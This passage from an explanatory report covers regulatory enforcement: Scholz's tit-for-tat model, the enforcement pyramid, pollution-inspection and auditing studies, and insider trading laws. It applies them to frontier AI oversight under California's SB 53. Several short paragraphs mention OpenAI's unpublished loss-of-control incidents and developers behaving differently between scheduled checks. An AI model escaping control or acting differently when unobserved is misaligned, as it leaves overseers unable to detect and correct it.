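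Harrington's model, with its lenient and strict inspection groups, also rewards good behavior with lighter treatment. Scholz added that a flexible regulator can let a firm achieve the purpose of a rule more cheaply than the rule's text allows. In a second example, a 10% saving for cooperative firms reduced the *w* required for cooperation from 0.67 to 0.23.

Scholz's analysis also qualifies the claim that a taller pyramid produces more cooperation. A bigger penalty helps only if it widens the gap between how the regulator treats cooperative and evasive firms. If everyone's expected penalty rises by the same amount, the incentive to cooperate does not change.

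### When cooperation breaks down

Tit for tat depends on the regulator finding out what the company did. Scholz treated slow or uncertain detection as lengthening each round of the game. The company's *w* per round falls from 0.8 to 0.64 if discovery takes two years, and to 0.41 if it takes four, at which point evasion becomes the company's better choice. In this example, the regulator has about three years to notice and respond, which is hard for an agency with a large territory. Scholz cited figures of 1,515 sites per OSHA inspector and 63 per California dairy inspector.

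Firms also stop cooperating if they don't expect to benefit later. A company close to bankruptcy cares little about next year's inspection, and one that expects the law to change may start evading it beforehand.

The regulator's own incentives can also undermine cooperation. If being flexible earns it political support that it values as much as preventing 26 tons of pollution, it will be flexible whatever the company does, and the company will evade every year. An ambitious regulator might instead use the time that cooperation saves to inspect the cooperative firms more strictly, which puts them in the top right cell, their worst outcome. The firms would then do better to resist together, although each would be tempted to leave the resistance to the others.

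More surprisingly, better monitoring can make cooperation harder to achieve. Part of the reward for cooperating is freedom from close supervision, and that reward shrinks if a regulator gets better at checking cooperative firms but not evasive ones. In the second example, this raised the *w* needed for cooperation from 0.67 to 0.92.

### The compliance trap

The company in Scholz's game cares only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted enforcement to strengthen people's sense that breaking the law is wrong, and a regulator can't do that alone. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, studied this problem in how Australia enforced its law against cartels, which are agreements between competitors not to compete. Australian businesses had regarded cartels as normal before parliament banned them.

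Parker argued that a regulator can make a penalty more effective by attaching a moral judgment to it. But if politicians do not treat the offense as serious, businesses see the judgment as unfair, which weakens their long-term compliance. Large companies may also lobby to have the regulator's powers reduced. Most regulators caught in this "compliance trap" will avoid that fight by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

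One possible reply is that regulators can build the political support they lack. Allan Fels, who chaired Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, from 1995 to 2003, publicized its cases aggressively. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) reports that he believed support from the public and small businesses would protect the ACCC from private lobbying by big companies. Big companies and their lawyers called his approach "trial by media", and his successor promised to be more discreet. Publicity may have protected the ACCC from one part of the trap while making the resentment worse.

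Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesized that the strategy's chances of success depend on whether regulators can align law and morality. If so, the pyramid would be better suited to enforcing a well-accepted duty than to establishing a new one.

### Capture, detection and mixed motives

Cooperation can also turn into capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In Grabosky and Braithwaite's study, regulators were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, if the same inspectors kept visiting the same companies, and if many inspectors had worked in the industry. These conditions help inspectors and companies trust each other, but also make it easier for an inspector to overlook a breach. The usual remedies, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, reduce the risk but damage the working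 relationships that persuasion depends on.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which gives public-interest groups a role alongside the regulator and the firm. For example, a trade union could help monitor safety in a factory and object if the inspector became too friendly with the managers. They described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. Scholz's model suggests that if outside groups threaten lawsuits or bad publicity whenever a regulator is flexible, the regulator may decide to be strict with everyone, and firms would lose their reward for cooperating.

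Another objection is that the pyramid helps only with breaches that somebody has found. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, argued that regulators should be responsive in how they detect breaches as well as how they punish them. Besides a firm's attitude, they should consider how the firm operates and understands its situation, and how well the regulatory system itself is performing. The way a regulator uses its resources can make this difficult. Baldwin and Black (2008) discussed a government department that deployed its staff and money so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections.

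Firms also have mixed motives, so it is hard to know which ones will respond to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite agreed that a company can look responsible one month and ruthless the next, and that a single manager can be both. They thought this favored their approach, because a regulator that always starts with persuasion and then responds to what the firm does doesn't have to predict which firms will cooperate.

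That reply assumes that inspectors can carry out the strategy and that firms understand it. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) identified three assumptions about inspectors: that they can tell which style is right, use it, and control its unintended effects. Firms also seem likely to misunderstand the strategy. A research review by Regulatory Frontlines, *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), warned that firms tend to see regulators as harsher than intended, and suggested explaining the strategy to them at the start of the relationship.

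### What happened when researchers tested the theory

The most direct test was Nielsen and Parker's (2009) *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, which used a survey that 999 large Australian businesses answered between mid-2004 and mid-2005. The study examined how firms thought they and the regulator had reacted to each other during an investigation. Nielsen and Parker tested two versions of the theory, tit for tat and one that drew on restorative justice, which emphasizes respectful discussion of the harm and how to repair it.

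They found little evidence that tit for tat was happening. Where it did happen, a small amount of evidence suggested that it affected firms' behavior as the theory predicts, but it did not affect their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative version affected attitudes, but none that it affected behavior. So neither version did everything Ayres and Braithwaite hoped for.

This evidence supports the theory only weakly, but it doesn't refute it. A strategy that regulators seldom follow is difficult to test, and the study measured what firms perceived. An inspector may have been escalating carefully without the firm noticing any pattern in the letters it received.

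Parker and Nielsen used the same survey to test whether a regulator's reputation mattered. They sorted businesses into those that saw the ACCC as threatening, those that saw it as unthreatening, and a minority that saw it as both strong and fair. Seeing it as a threat had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Seeing it as strong and fair was associated with better compliance management and better attitudes. This fits the theory, but the cause could run the other way, since a well-managed company may have had more pleasant dealings with the ACCC. Parker and Nielsen also thought that a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. Good compliance management also doesn't guarantee compliance in substance, since a company with training courses and a compliance department can still fix prices.

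Braithwaite himself is more optimistic, and his *Responsive regulation* lists several publications as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. But Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) concluded from a broad range of international research that nobody yet knows whether responsive regulation does better on average than the alternatives, or when it works best.

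### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI has some of the features that help cooperation. Only a handful of companies are large enough to face the heavier duties in California's SB 53, and officials will deal with them repeatedly as the companies release new models. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The EU's AI Office similarly prefers to begin with dialogue.

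The biggest obstacle is that a regulator can't respond to a developer's last move without knowing what it was. Public documents may not reveal it, if California is right that OpenAI left most of its loss-of-control incidents unpublished. Scholz's point about monitoring also applies here. A developer that lets outsiders test its models is easier to check than one that doesn't, so a regulator that acts on whatever it can see may punish developers for being open.

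Slow detection weakens compliance more when developers release models quickly. The company in Scholz's first example complies as long as it expects a response within about three years. A developer in a close race might value money next year half as much as money now, because an early lead could decide who wins the market. With the same costs, it would comply only if it expected a response within a year, and by then it may have replaced the model in question.

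A race can also make cheating more profitable. Suppose that evading a flexible regulator let Scholz's company launch a product early and earn an extra $2 million. The company could gain $1 million one year by evading and lose $4 million the next by complying under strict enforcement. Its average loss would be $1.5 million a year, compared with $2 million for steady compliance, so even a perfectly patient company would cheat every second year. To deter a company with a *w* of 0.8, the regulator would have to stay strict for three years after each breach.

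SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, another idea from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*. Under that model, firms write their own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firms fail to. SB 53 leaves out the approval, so the parties can disagree about whether a breach has happened, as they did over the safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that sincerely believes it has complied will see a strict response as harassment and have less reason to cooperate next time. If OpenAI's framework had needed approval, officials could have settled the disputed wording before the release.

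California's pyramid is also spread awkwardly across several laws. SB 53 provides a capped fine, and the stronger measures come from older and broader laws, such as the one the Attorney General used to seek court-ordered changes at OpenAI. The most drastic measure, taking a widely used model offline, would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, which is also the weakness of the power to take a television station off the air. OpenAI's complaint that the state had singled it out is the kind of reaction Parker described, but one spokesperson's statement doesn't show that the company has become less willing to comply.

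Watchdogs such as the Midas Project already play part of the role that tripartism would give them, but they rely mostly on what developers publish and cannot sue under SB 53.

The theory fits worst where harm is irreversible. Under tit for tat, the regulator accepts that a firm may get away with one breach before the response comes. In Scholz's example, that breach adds 50 tons of pollution. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, even if the regulator responds strictly the following year.

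Regulators can deal with this by having a severe power they can use before a product is released. Australia's drug regulators were among those that rarely used their powers, but they could keep a product off the market. They could be friendly because a company that failed to persuade them could not sell the drug. An AI regulator with a similar veto could still settle most questions by discussion, but it would need enough expertise to judge each model quickly, and its mistakes would delay safe models. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no such veto, so his penalties can only follow a release.

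## How did polluters respond to inspections, fines and enforcement pauses?

Theories of enforcement depend on what firms believe about the enforcer, which is hard to observe. Pollution is easier to measure, and regulators have decades of records on inspections and fines, so researchers can compare what an enforcer did with how much firms polluted afterward.

### How one fine affected other mills

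Punishing one firm may deter others, an effect known as general deterrence. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward looked for this effect in records from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two water pollutants every month, so the records show violations whether or not an inspector had visited.

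Regulators in 23 jurisdictions recorded 423 violations by mills but imposed only 24 fines for them, and 15 of the jurisdictions imposed none. The average fine was $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation when spread across all the violations. Even so, only about 2% of mills broke their pollution limits in a typical month.

After a regulator fined one mill, the chance of a violation at mills across the state fell by an average of 64% over the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, whose chance of a violation fell by 67%. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

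Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that mills don't know how strict their regulator is and learn from fines on their neighbors. A mill that sees several violations by others go unpunished may likewise lower its estimate of the risk of being fined. The effect of a fine seems to fade. The estimated reduction was 27% in the second year, and the data cannot rule out that the effect had disappeared by then.

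Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling the fine would have reduced them by only about 7%. This weakens the case for rare, enormous fines, which are the cheapest deterrent in Becker's theory. If firms judge a regulator by its recent actions, the regulator has to impose a fine from time to time to stay credible.

The mills did not respond detectably to formal notices and orders that carried no fine. This is only weak evidence against the enforcement pyramid, in which warnings are supposed to produce much of the compliance, because there were only 44 of these actions and the study did not cover informal persuasion such as phone calls. Ayres and Braithwaite would also expect warnings to fail where firms doubt that a penalty will follow.

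Mills might have responded to a fine by lying in their reports instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward thought this unlikely, because employees who falsify reports can go to prison and because mills did not report noticeably more violations when an inspector was present. Regulators might also have imposed fines after unusually bad periods, when violations would have fallen anyway. But the average fine came more than five months after the violation, while unexplained spikes in violations lasted about three months at most. The bigger weakness is that the result depends on 24 fines in eight jurisdictions.

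### What happened when penalties escalated

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air pollution law roughly in line with Harrington's model, treating firms more harshly if they have already broken the rules. It classes the worst offenders as "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and larger fines.

The 2018 working paper version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* describes a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, a valve that should have been open was closed, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had a minor release the next year, similar to ones before the leak, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery lost the status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

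Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this system achieves. They used over 2.3 million quarterly plant records, covering nearly every industrial facility in high-polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. From these they estimated how costly plants found fines, inspections and new equipment, then simulated what the plants would do under different rules.

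If the EPA had fined all violators on the same scale, regardless of status, and collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would have been 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level without escalation, the EPA would have had to collect 519% more in fines. Escalation therefore let a regulator that dislikes imposing fines impose far fewer of them, because plants invested to avoid or escape the harsher treatment.

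Blundell and colleagues estimated that being a high priority violator was in itself as bad for the average plant as an extra fine of $10,900 per quarter, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation and its relations with the local community. They also found that making fines escalate even more steeply would have had only a small effect on pollution. A regulator without escalating fines has a lot to gain from introducing them, but one that already has them may gain little from a harsher top penalty.

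These results are simulated; the EPA did not abolish escalation anywhere. The estimates assume that plants look ahead and understand how their status will affect future penalties. A plant that didn't know about the list would have no reason to invest to stay off it.

### Why inspectors did better when they chose their targets

An enforcer's discretion includes choosing whom to inspect as well as whom to punish. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured the value of choosing whom to inspect in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's pollution control board, they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random too.

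Compliance rose only slightly. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had reported in a preliminary analysis that plants that received the extra visits were more likely to be cited for violations and threatened with closure. The researchers first attributed the small rise in compliance to the several steps that remain between an inspection and an actual penalty. Their later work pointed to poor targeting, as the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board had chosen itself.

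The two explanations fit together. The board reserves its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so an extra visit to a plant slightly over it will probably not lead to anything the owner fears.

The researchers modeled how the board chooses which plants to inspect so they could separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of random ones. The board sees a rough signal of how dirty each plant is and concentrates on those that look worst. Half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those the board expects to be the dirtiest may receive ten. In the simulations, inspections the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

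Yet the board had poor information about pollution. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme violators, and only they face serious penalties. Ten random inspections would find one of them on average. If the board has a vague idea of where to look, and three of the ten plants it picks are extreme violators, it does three times as well as chance even though it is wrong 70% of the time.

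Better information should make this kind of discretion more valuable, and some evidence from China supports this. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that after real-time air monitors were introduced, officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and pollution fell.

The Gujarat study supports letting a regulator choose where to inspect, but its model assumes that the board made those choices to reduce pollution as much as possible. An official who wanted to protect a political ally could use the same freedom to avoid inspecting the ally's plant. American law guards against this by limiting the choice. Shimshack and Ward note that a Supreme Court ruling required the EPA to select plants on neutral grounds, such as location and the time since the last inspection. The Gujarat evidence suggests that under such a rule, inspectors will spend more of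 their time at plants that are already fairly clean.

### Auditors who worked for the firms they audited

Gujarat's regulator had another source of information, but it was corrupt. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, which they chose and paid. On paper, a plant that failed to submit a report could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor that submitted an inaccurate one could lose its certification.

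Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the required measurements. The regulator thought the reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry representatives went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these private audits. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

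1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

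Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

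Six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think owners realized that the regulator would now receive reliable readings. This was actual compliance, and it came from better information, with no increase in legal penalties.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Other evidence from the study suggests the accuracy payments helped. Gujarat later adopted at least one of the changes. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the state introduced software in March 2015 that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant.

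Assigning a monitor doesn't guarantee that it will stay independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities that awarded contracts to the companies assigned to run their air monitoring stations. Air pollution readings dropped noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract. The sudden drop could mean that the contract influenced the readings, and a reform that controls only the auditor's fee would not address that influence.

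### What polluters did on unmonitored days

Polluters can also respond to the timing of enforcement. Many American air monitors run only one day in six to save money, and the EPA publishes each year's schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to study pollution on the other five days. His main sample covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

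| Monitoring | How much worse the air was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Every sixth day, after a month when pollution exceeded the annual standard | More than 7% |
| Every sixth day, when recent pollution was far below the standard | No detectable difference |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, not statistically significant |
| Every day (comparing the same dates) | No detectable difference |
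| Every sixth day, for hazardous pollutants with no legal limit | No detectable difference |

When a monitoring site closed, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days disappeared, even though the calendar still marked the same days for monitoring. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others, so before the closures polluters had mostly been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it to unmonitored ones.

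Zou suspects that local governments helped hundreds of separate factories and drivers coordinate in this way. The EPA judges whether a whole county meets the air standard, and a county that fails faces tighter rules for its factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects. Local officials know when the county is close to the limit. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings in which local officials asked residents to reduce pollution, for example by driving less. Officials were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day.

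This explains only part of the gap, since Zou estimates that monitoring influenced about 100 of the warnings. The satellite data are also limited, because the satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air below it, while a ground monitor usually averages a full day. But neither limitation would produce a difference that recurs every sixth day and disappears when the monitor closes.

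The gap makes it hard to classify these counties as compliant or noncompliant. The official readings were accurate, but only for monitored days, when the air was cleaner. Daily monitoring would solve the problem, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that it would cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

Local agencies can also stop measuring pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. If a regulator treats missing data as innocent, the agencies that run the monitors have a reason to shut them down more often.

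### What happened when the EPA announced a pause

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the EPA announced that it would not pursue firms for missing routine monitoring and reporting if the pandemic was making these difficult. It also suggested that it might not seek penalties for some breaches of pollution limits, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The limits stayed in force. Brookings' *Amid COVID-19, don't ignore the links between poor air quality* reported that the policy was due to expire on August 31.

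The EPA's announcement that it would cut back enforcement during COVID gave researchers an unusual chance to see what happens when a regulator openly lowers the expected penalty. Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson of American University compared counties with at least six sites on a federal register of toxic releases to counties with five or fewer. In the version of the study described by Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*, particulate pollution rose 14% in the more industrial counties after the announcement. The researchers concluded that the policy had caused the increase.

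They also linked the extra pollution to illness, but their estimates varied between versions of the study. Grist reported 53% more COVID-19 cases and 10% more deaths in the affected counties, while Canary Media and Brookings reported 39% more cases and 19% more deaths. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA at the time, dismissed the study.

The pollution estimate is more relevant here than the health estimates. It is plausible, because if one fine can reduce violations across a state, a public promise of leniency could increase them. But the cause is difficult to isolate because the pandemic was changing traffic, factory output and staffing in the same weeks, and it probably affected industrial counties differently from others. A plant that lacked staff to maintain its filters might have polluted more under any enforcement policy. The EPA also relaxed reporting and penalties together, so the comparison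 can't show which one mattered. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiments, where a lottery decided which plants got the new treatment.

### What carries over to AI

Nearly all of this evidence depends on pollution being measurable and subject to a legal limit. A mill's manager can look at a reading and know that the mill is 10% over its limit. Most AI safety duties involve neither a measurable quantity nor a limit to compare it with, so a developer can't check a safeguard in the same way. California's SB 53 does not set a maximum level of catastrophic risk, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that even a model's autonomy is hard to measure.

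General deterrence could still be strong in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, they watch each other closely, and a single official would bring every case under SB 53. But the mills all had limits on the same pollutants, so when one was fined, the rest learned what kind of conduct the regulator would punish. Each AI developer writes its own safety framework, so if California fined one for breaking its framework, the others would learn that the Attorney General was willing to sue, though they would learn less about which of their own practices were at risk. Such a fine would therefore reduce enforcement uncertainty more than legal uncertainty. The evidence from the mills applies better to duties that anyone can check, such as publishing a required report.

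There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could look at all of them and would mainly have to choose which of their claims to check, whereas the Gujarat board had to choose among thousands of plants. But the freedom to choose which safety tests to examine won't help staff much if they can't tell a strong test from a weak one.

The auditing reform seems easier to copy. A developer that selects and pays its own outside evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own auditor. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Rechecking might be simpler than it was in Gujarat, because a second team can run the same test on the same model, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. However, a recheck catches only misreported results. If the test measures the wrong thing, both teams will honestly report the same misleading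 number. The Gujarat plants also cut pollution because a truthful reading above the limit could lead to a penalty, but a truthful report about an AI model may have no such consequence if the law doesn't say how much risk is too much.

Zou's results suggest that regulators should be careful about when they carry out checks. SB 53 requires developers to publish certain documents with each new model, which gives them a known date to prepare for. Their conduct between releases, including how they use unreleased models internally, is harder for outsiders to see. Unannounced checks would help, but it would be hard to tell whether companies behaved differently between checks. Zou could detect the gap in air quality because a satellite had recorded the days that the official monitors missed. AI companies are not subject to any equivalent monitoring, and even California's figures on OpenAI's loss-of-control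 incidents came from OpenAI.

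## What did financial laws change before anyone was prosecuted?

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using important information that the public doesn't have. Nobody can measure it directly, so economists look at how it affects other investors. Someone who buys a share may be buying from an insider who knows it is overpriced. Investors who expect this will pay less for shares, which raises the company's cost of equity, the return it has to offer shareholders. If an insider trading law works, the cost of equity should fall.

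*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) covers all 103 countries that had stock markets. Of these, 87 had an insider trading law, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it. The cost of equity did not change when a country introduced a law, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution.

Mexico, one of the 49, passed an insider trading law in 1975 and had not enforced it by 1998. In his keynote address *When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya reported that Mexican companies' share prices didn't move when the companies announced news between 1994 and 1997. He and his colleagues considered five explanations and ruled out all but rampant insider trading, which would have moved the prices before the public heard the news.

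### How an unenforced law could be worse than none

The 2002 results suggest that an unenforced law is useless. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*, argued that it can be harmful. Their argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between Scholz's company and its regulator. Suppose two traders each score 3 if both follow a rule and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that trader scores 4 and the other scores 1. Without a law requiring them to follow the rule, both break it and score 2. A strictly enforced law would raise both scores to 3.

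Now suppose the law exists but nobody enforces it, and one trader obeys anyway, out of conscience or caution. That trader scores 1, which is worse than having no law. The two scores add up to 5, compared with 4 in the lawless case, so this step shows harm only to the law-abiding. To show that companies can lose too, Bhattacharya and Daouk built a model of a stock market:

1. Each share will turn out to be worth $1 more or $1 less than its expected value. Insiders have a hint about which, and can pay for research that makes them certain.
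2. With no law, every insider trades on the hint, and the research isn't worth its cost.
3. With an unenforced law, honest insiders stop trading. The rest make larger trades, so the research becomes worthwhile.
4. Dealers can't tell who is an insider, so they protect themselves by offering less for every share. Companies that issue new shares receive that lower price.

Let *γ* be the number of insiders per ordinary trader, *q* the chance that the hint is right, and *f* the share of insiders who will break an unenforced law. The price falls by (2*q* − 1)*γ* / (1 + *γ*) dollars with no law and by *fγ* / (1 + *fγ*) dollars with an unenforced one. The table gives an invented example with one insider for every two ordinary traders, a hint that is right 60% of the time, and half the insiders willing to break the law.

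| | Insiders who trade | Chance they are right | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced law | None | Not applicable | 0 |
| No law | All | 60% | 6.7 cents |
| Unenforced law | Half | 100% | 20 cents |

In this example, the unenforced law does harm if more than one insider in seven ignores it. If the hint were right 80% of the time, the law would do harm only if more than half ignored it, because trading would already do more damage without a law.

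The third step is the weak point. Bhattacharya and Daouk assume that the remaining insiders trade two shares each instead of one, and the result depends on that assumption. If each insider could still trade only one share, the law would not change whether the research was worth buying. It would still help a little by removing some of the insiders.

### Did unenforced laws raise the cost of equity?

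To test the theory, Bhattacharya and Daouk used monthly share returns from 55 countries between 1969 and 1998. They assumed that investors expect enforcement when a law passes, but that this expectation falls by almost two thirds each year without it.

In developed countries, an unenforced law had no detectable effect on the cost of equity. In emerging markets it raised the cost, which the theory predicts if more insiders there ignore the law. When countries enforced their laws, the cost fell in both groups.

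The estimated harm in emerging markets, about 2.7 percentage points a month, is hard to believe because it exceeds the average monthly return of almost every stock market in the sample. Simpler versions of the test gave about 1.0 and 2.1 points. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since the result also appeared when Bhattacharya and Daouk compared countries by corruption instead of wealth. But it did not appear when they estimated how many people obey the law from trust, the protection of minority shareholders or the proportion of foreign investors.

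They also had to treat the first prosecution as the start of enforcement, so a country where a credible threat of prosecution deterred everyone would look the same in their data as one where the authorities never enforced the law.

### Would the argument apply to AI developers?

Bhattacharya and Daouk limit their claim to laws against conduct that harms others but also protects the violator. An insider who trades, for example, gains some protection against other insiders. The claim excludes pollution laws because polluting doesn't protect a factory from other polluters. A factory that cleans up its discharges pays for the cleanup, but its neighbors' pollution hurts it no more than before.

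Skipping safety work is closer to insider trading if AI developers are in a race. A company that delays a model for three months of testing could lose customers and staff to a rival that skips the testing, but it would keep its position if it skipped the testing too. The argument applies only if all the developers would prefer that everyone test, and if some would obey a testing rule without enforcement while others would not.

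A developer that ignored the rule would also have to behave worse because its rivals were obeying it. It might use the extra revenue from its early release to train a more dangerous model sooner. But it might use its lead to slow down and test more, and then the law would make both it and its rivals more careful. Bhattacharya and Daouk's model doesn't show which is more likely, because it assumes that those who still break the law do so more.

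The argument is weakest for duties that are easy to meet. Publishing a risk report takes a developer little effort, so a rival that fails to publish one gains almost nothing. Under California's SB 53, a company worried about falling behind can also write itself a less demanding safety framework. Some developers had frameworks before the law, so even without it, not every developer would have ignored safety.

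### What happened when Europe strengthened its regulators

European countries provide a better test of whether enforcement matters, because they adopted the same rules at different times. In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2011; journal version 2016), Christensen, Hail and Leuz studied two European Union directives, one on insider trading and market manipulation and the other on company reporting. Most countries already had rules on both subjects. The directives mainly required them to give a public authority the powers to enforce those rules.

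National parliaments put the first directive into effect between April 2004 and January 2007, and the second between January 2007 and August 2009. Christensen and colleagues could therefore compare countries where a directive was already in effect with those where it was not. They measured liquidity, which is how cheaply investors can trade shares without moving the price. Liquidity rose by about 10% after each directive, saving the average company's investors between $130,000 and $430,000 a year in trading costs.

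Liquidity improved even before the new authorities took their first enforcement action. This qualifies the 2002 finding that the cost of equity fell only after a prosecution. Investors can respond to a regulator that looks able and willing to act, even if it has not yet punished anyone.

Liquidity rose most in countries that had regulated well in the past and also put the new rules into effect strictly, for example by giving the regulator more staff and stronger penalties. It did not rise in countries that were weak in both respects, so the same rules widened the gap between strong and weak countries. This supports the view that an unenforced rule achieves little, but not that it does harm, since liquidity in the weak countries did not fall. *The Need for Both Strong Regulators and Strong Laws* (2012), however, found that strong law combined with weak regulation might worsen market conditions.

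Accounting rules give similar results. Many countries began requiring companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards in the 2000s, and earlier research had credited the new standards with improving markets. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, recorded when 56 countries changed how they enforced company reporting. In the European Union and its close partners, the gains around the switch were limited to Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had all strengthened enforcement at the same time. Liquidity in those five countries rose by 18% to 23%.

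Two further comparisons suggest that enforcement, or something that changed with it, mattered more than the standards. Some companies had adopted the standards before they had to, so the requirement changed little about their accounts. Their liquidity still rose, but only in the countries that strengthened enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards, and liquidity rose there too.

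### Do countries that prosecute differ in other ways?

A government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be improving its courts and civil service, and investors might be responding to those improvements. Bhattacharya and Daouk found that countries were more likely to pass and enforce insider trading laws when law and order or the quality of the bureaucracy improved. Countries were also more likely to enforce after the cost of equity had already fallen, so some of the causation may run the other way. They tried to account for these problems by comparing each country with itself over time and by modeling what leads governments to pass laws and prosecute. Their main result held, but these adjustments can't account for every reform that happened around the same time.

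The timing of the European directives is less open to this objection. Officials had agreed on the rules years before they took effect, and each country's start date depended largely on its slow legislative process. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that markets were improving in the year before the rules took effect. Their accounting study is weaker evidence, because governments chose when to strengthen enforcement and may have changed other things in the same period, such as the regulation of auditors.

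Evidence from a single country isn't affected by differences between national institutions. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Pagnotta, 2023) examined 530 investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. When expected penalties rose, people trading illegally on inside information didn't stop, but they traded less aggressively and concentrated on more valuable tips.

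Kedia and Rajgopal (2011) asked in *Do the SEC’s Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* whether American companies behave better when the regulator is nearby. They studied 331 companies that corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 because irregularities had inflated their profits. Such corrections were three and a half times more likely in counties more than 100 km from an SEC office than in closer ones.

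Kedia and Rajgopal offered two explanations. Managers near an SEC office may learn informally what the agency objects to, through lawyers who used to work there or news of a nearby company's trouble with the SEC. The SEC also had a limited budget and was more likely to investigate companies close to its offices, which gave them more reason to be careful. Only 23% of the companies that corrected their accounts faced SEC action.

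Distance may also reflect which companies choose to be near the regulator. *Catch Me If You Can* (Calluzzo, Wang and Wu, 2015) found that companies that may have been committing fraud were more likely to move their headquarters to places where the local SEC office was less strict. Corrections also reveal only misreporting that was discovered. If distant companies were less likely to be caught, the true gap would be larger than Kedia and Rajgopal measured.

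### Foreign bribery: decades of neglect, then a crackdown and a pause

Enforcement can also change while the law stays the same. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 prohibits companies from bribing foreign officials, but until about 2000 the Justice Department and the SEC together brought only around three cases a year.

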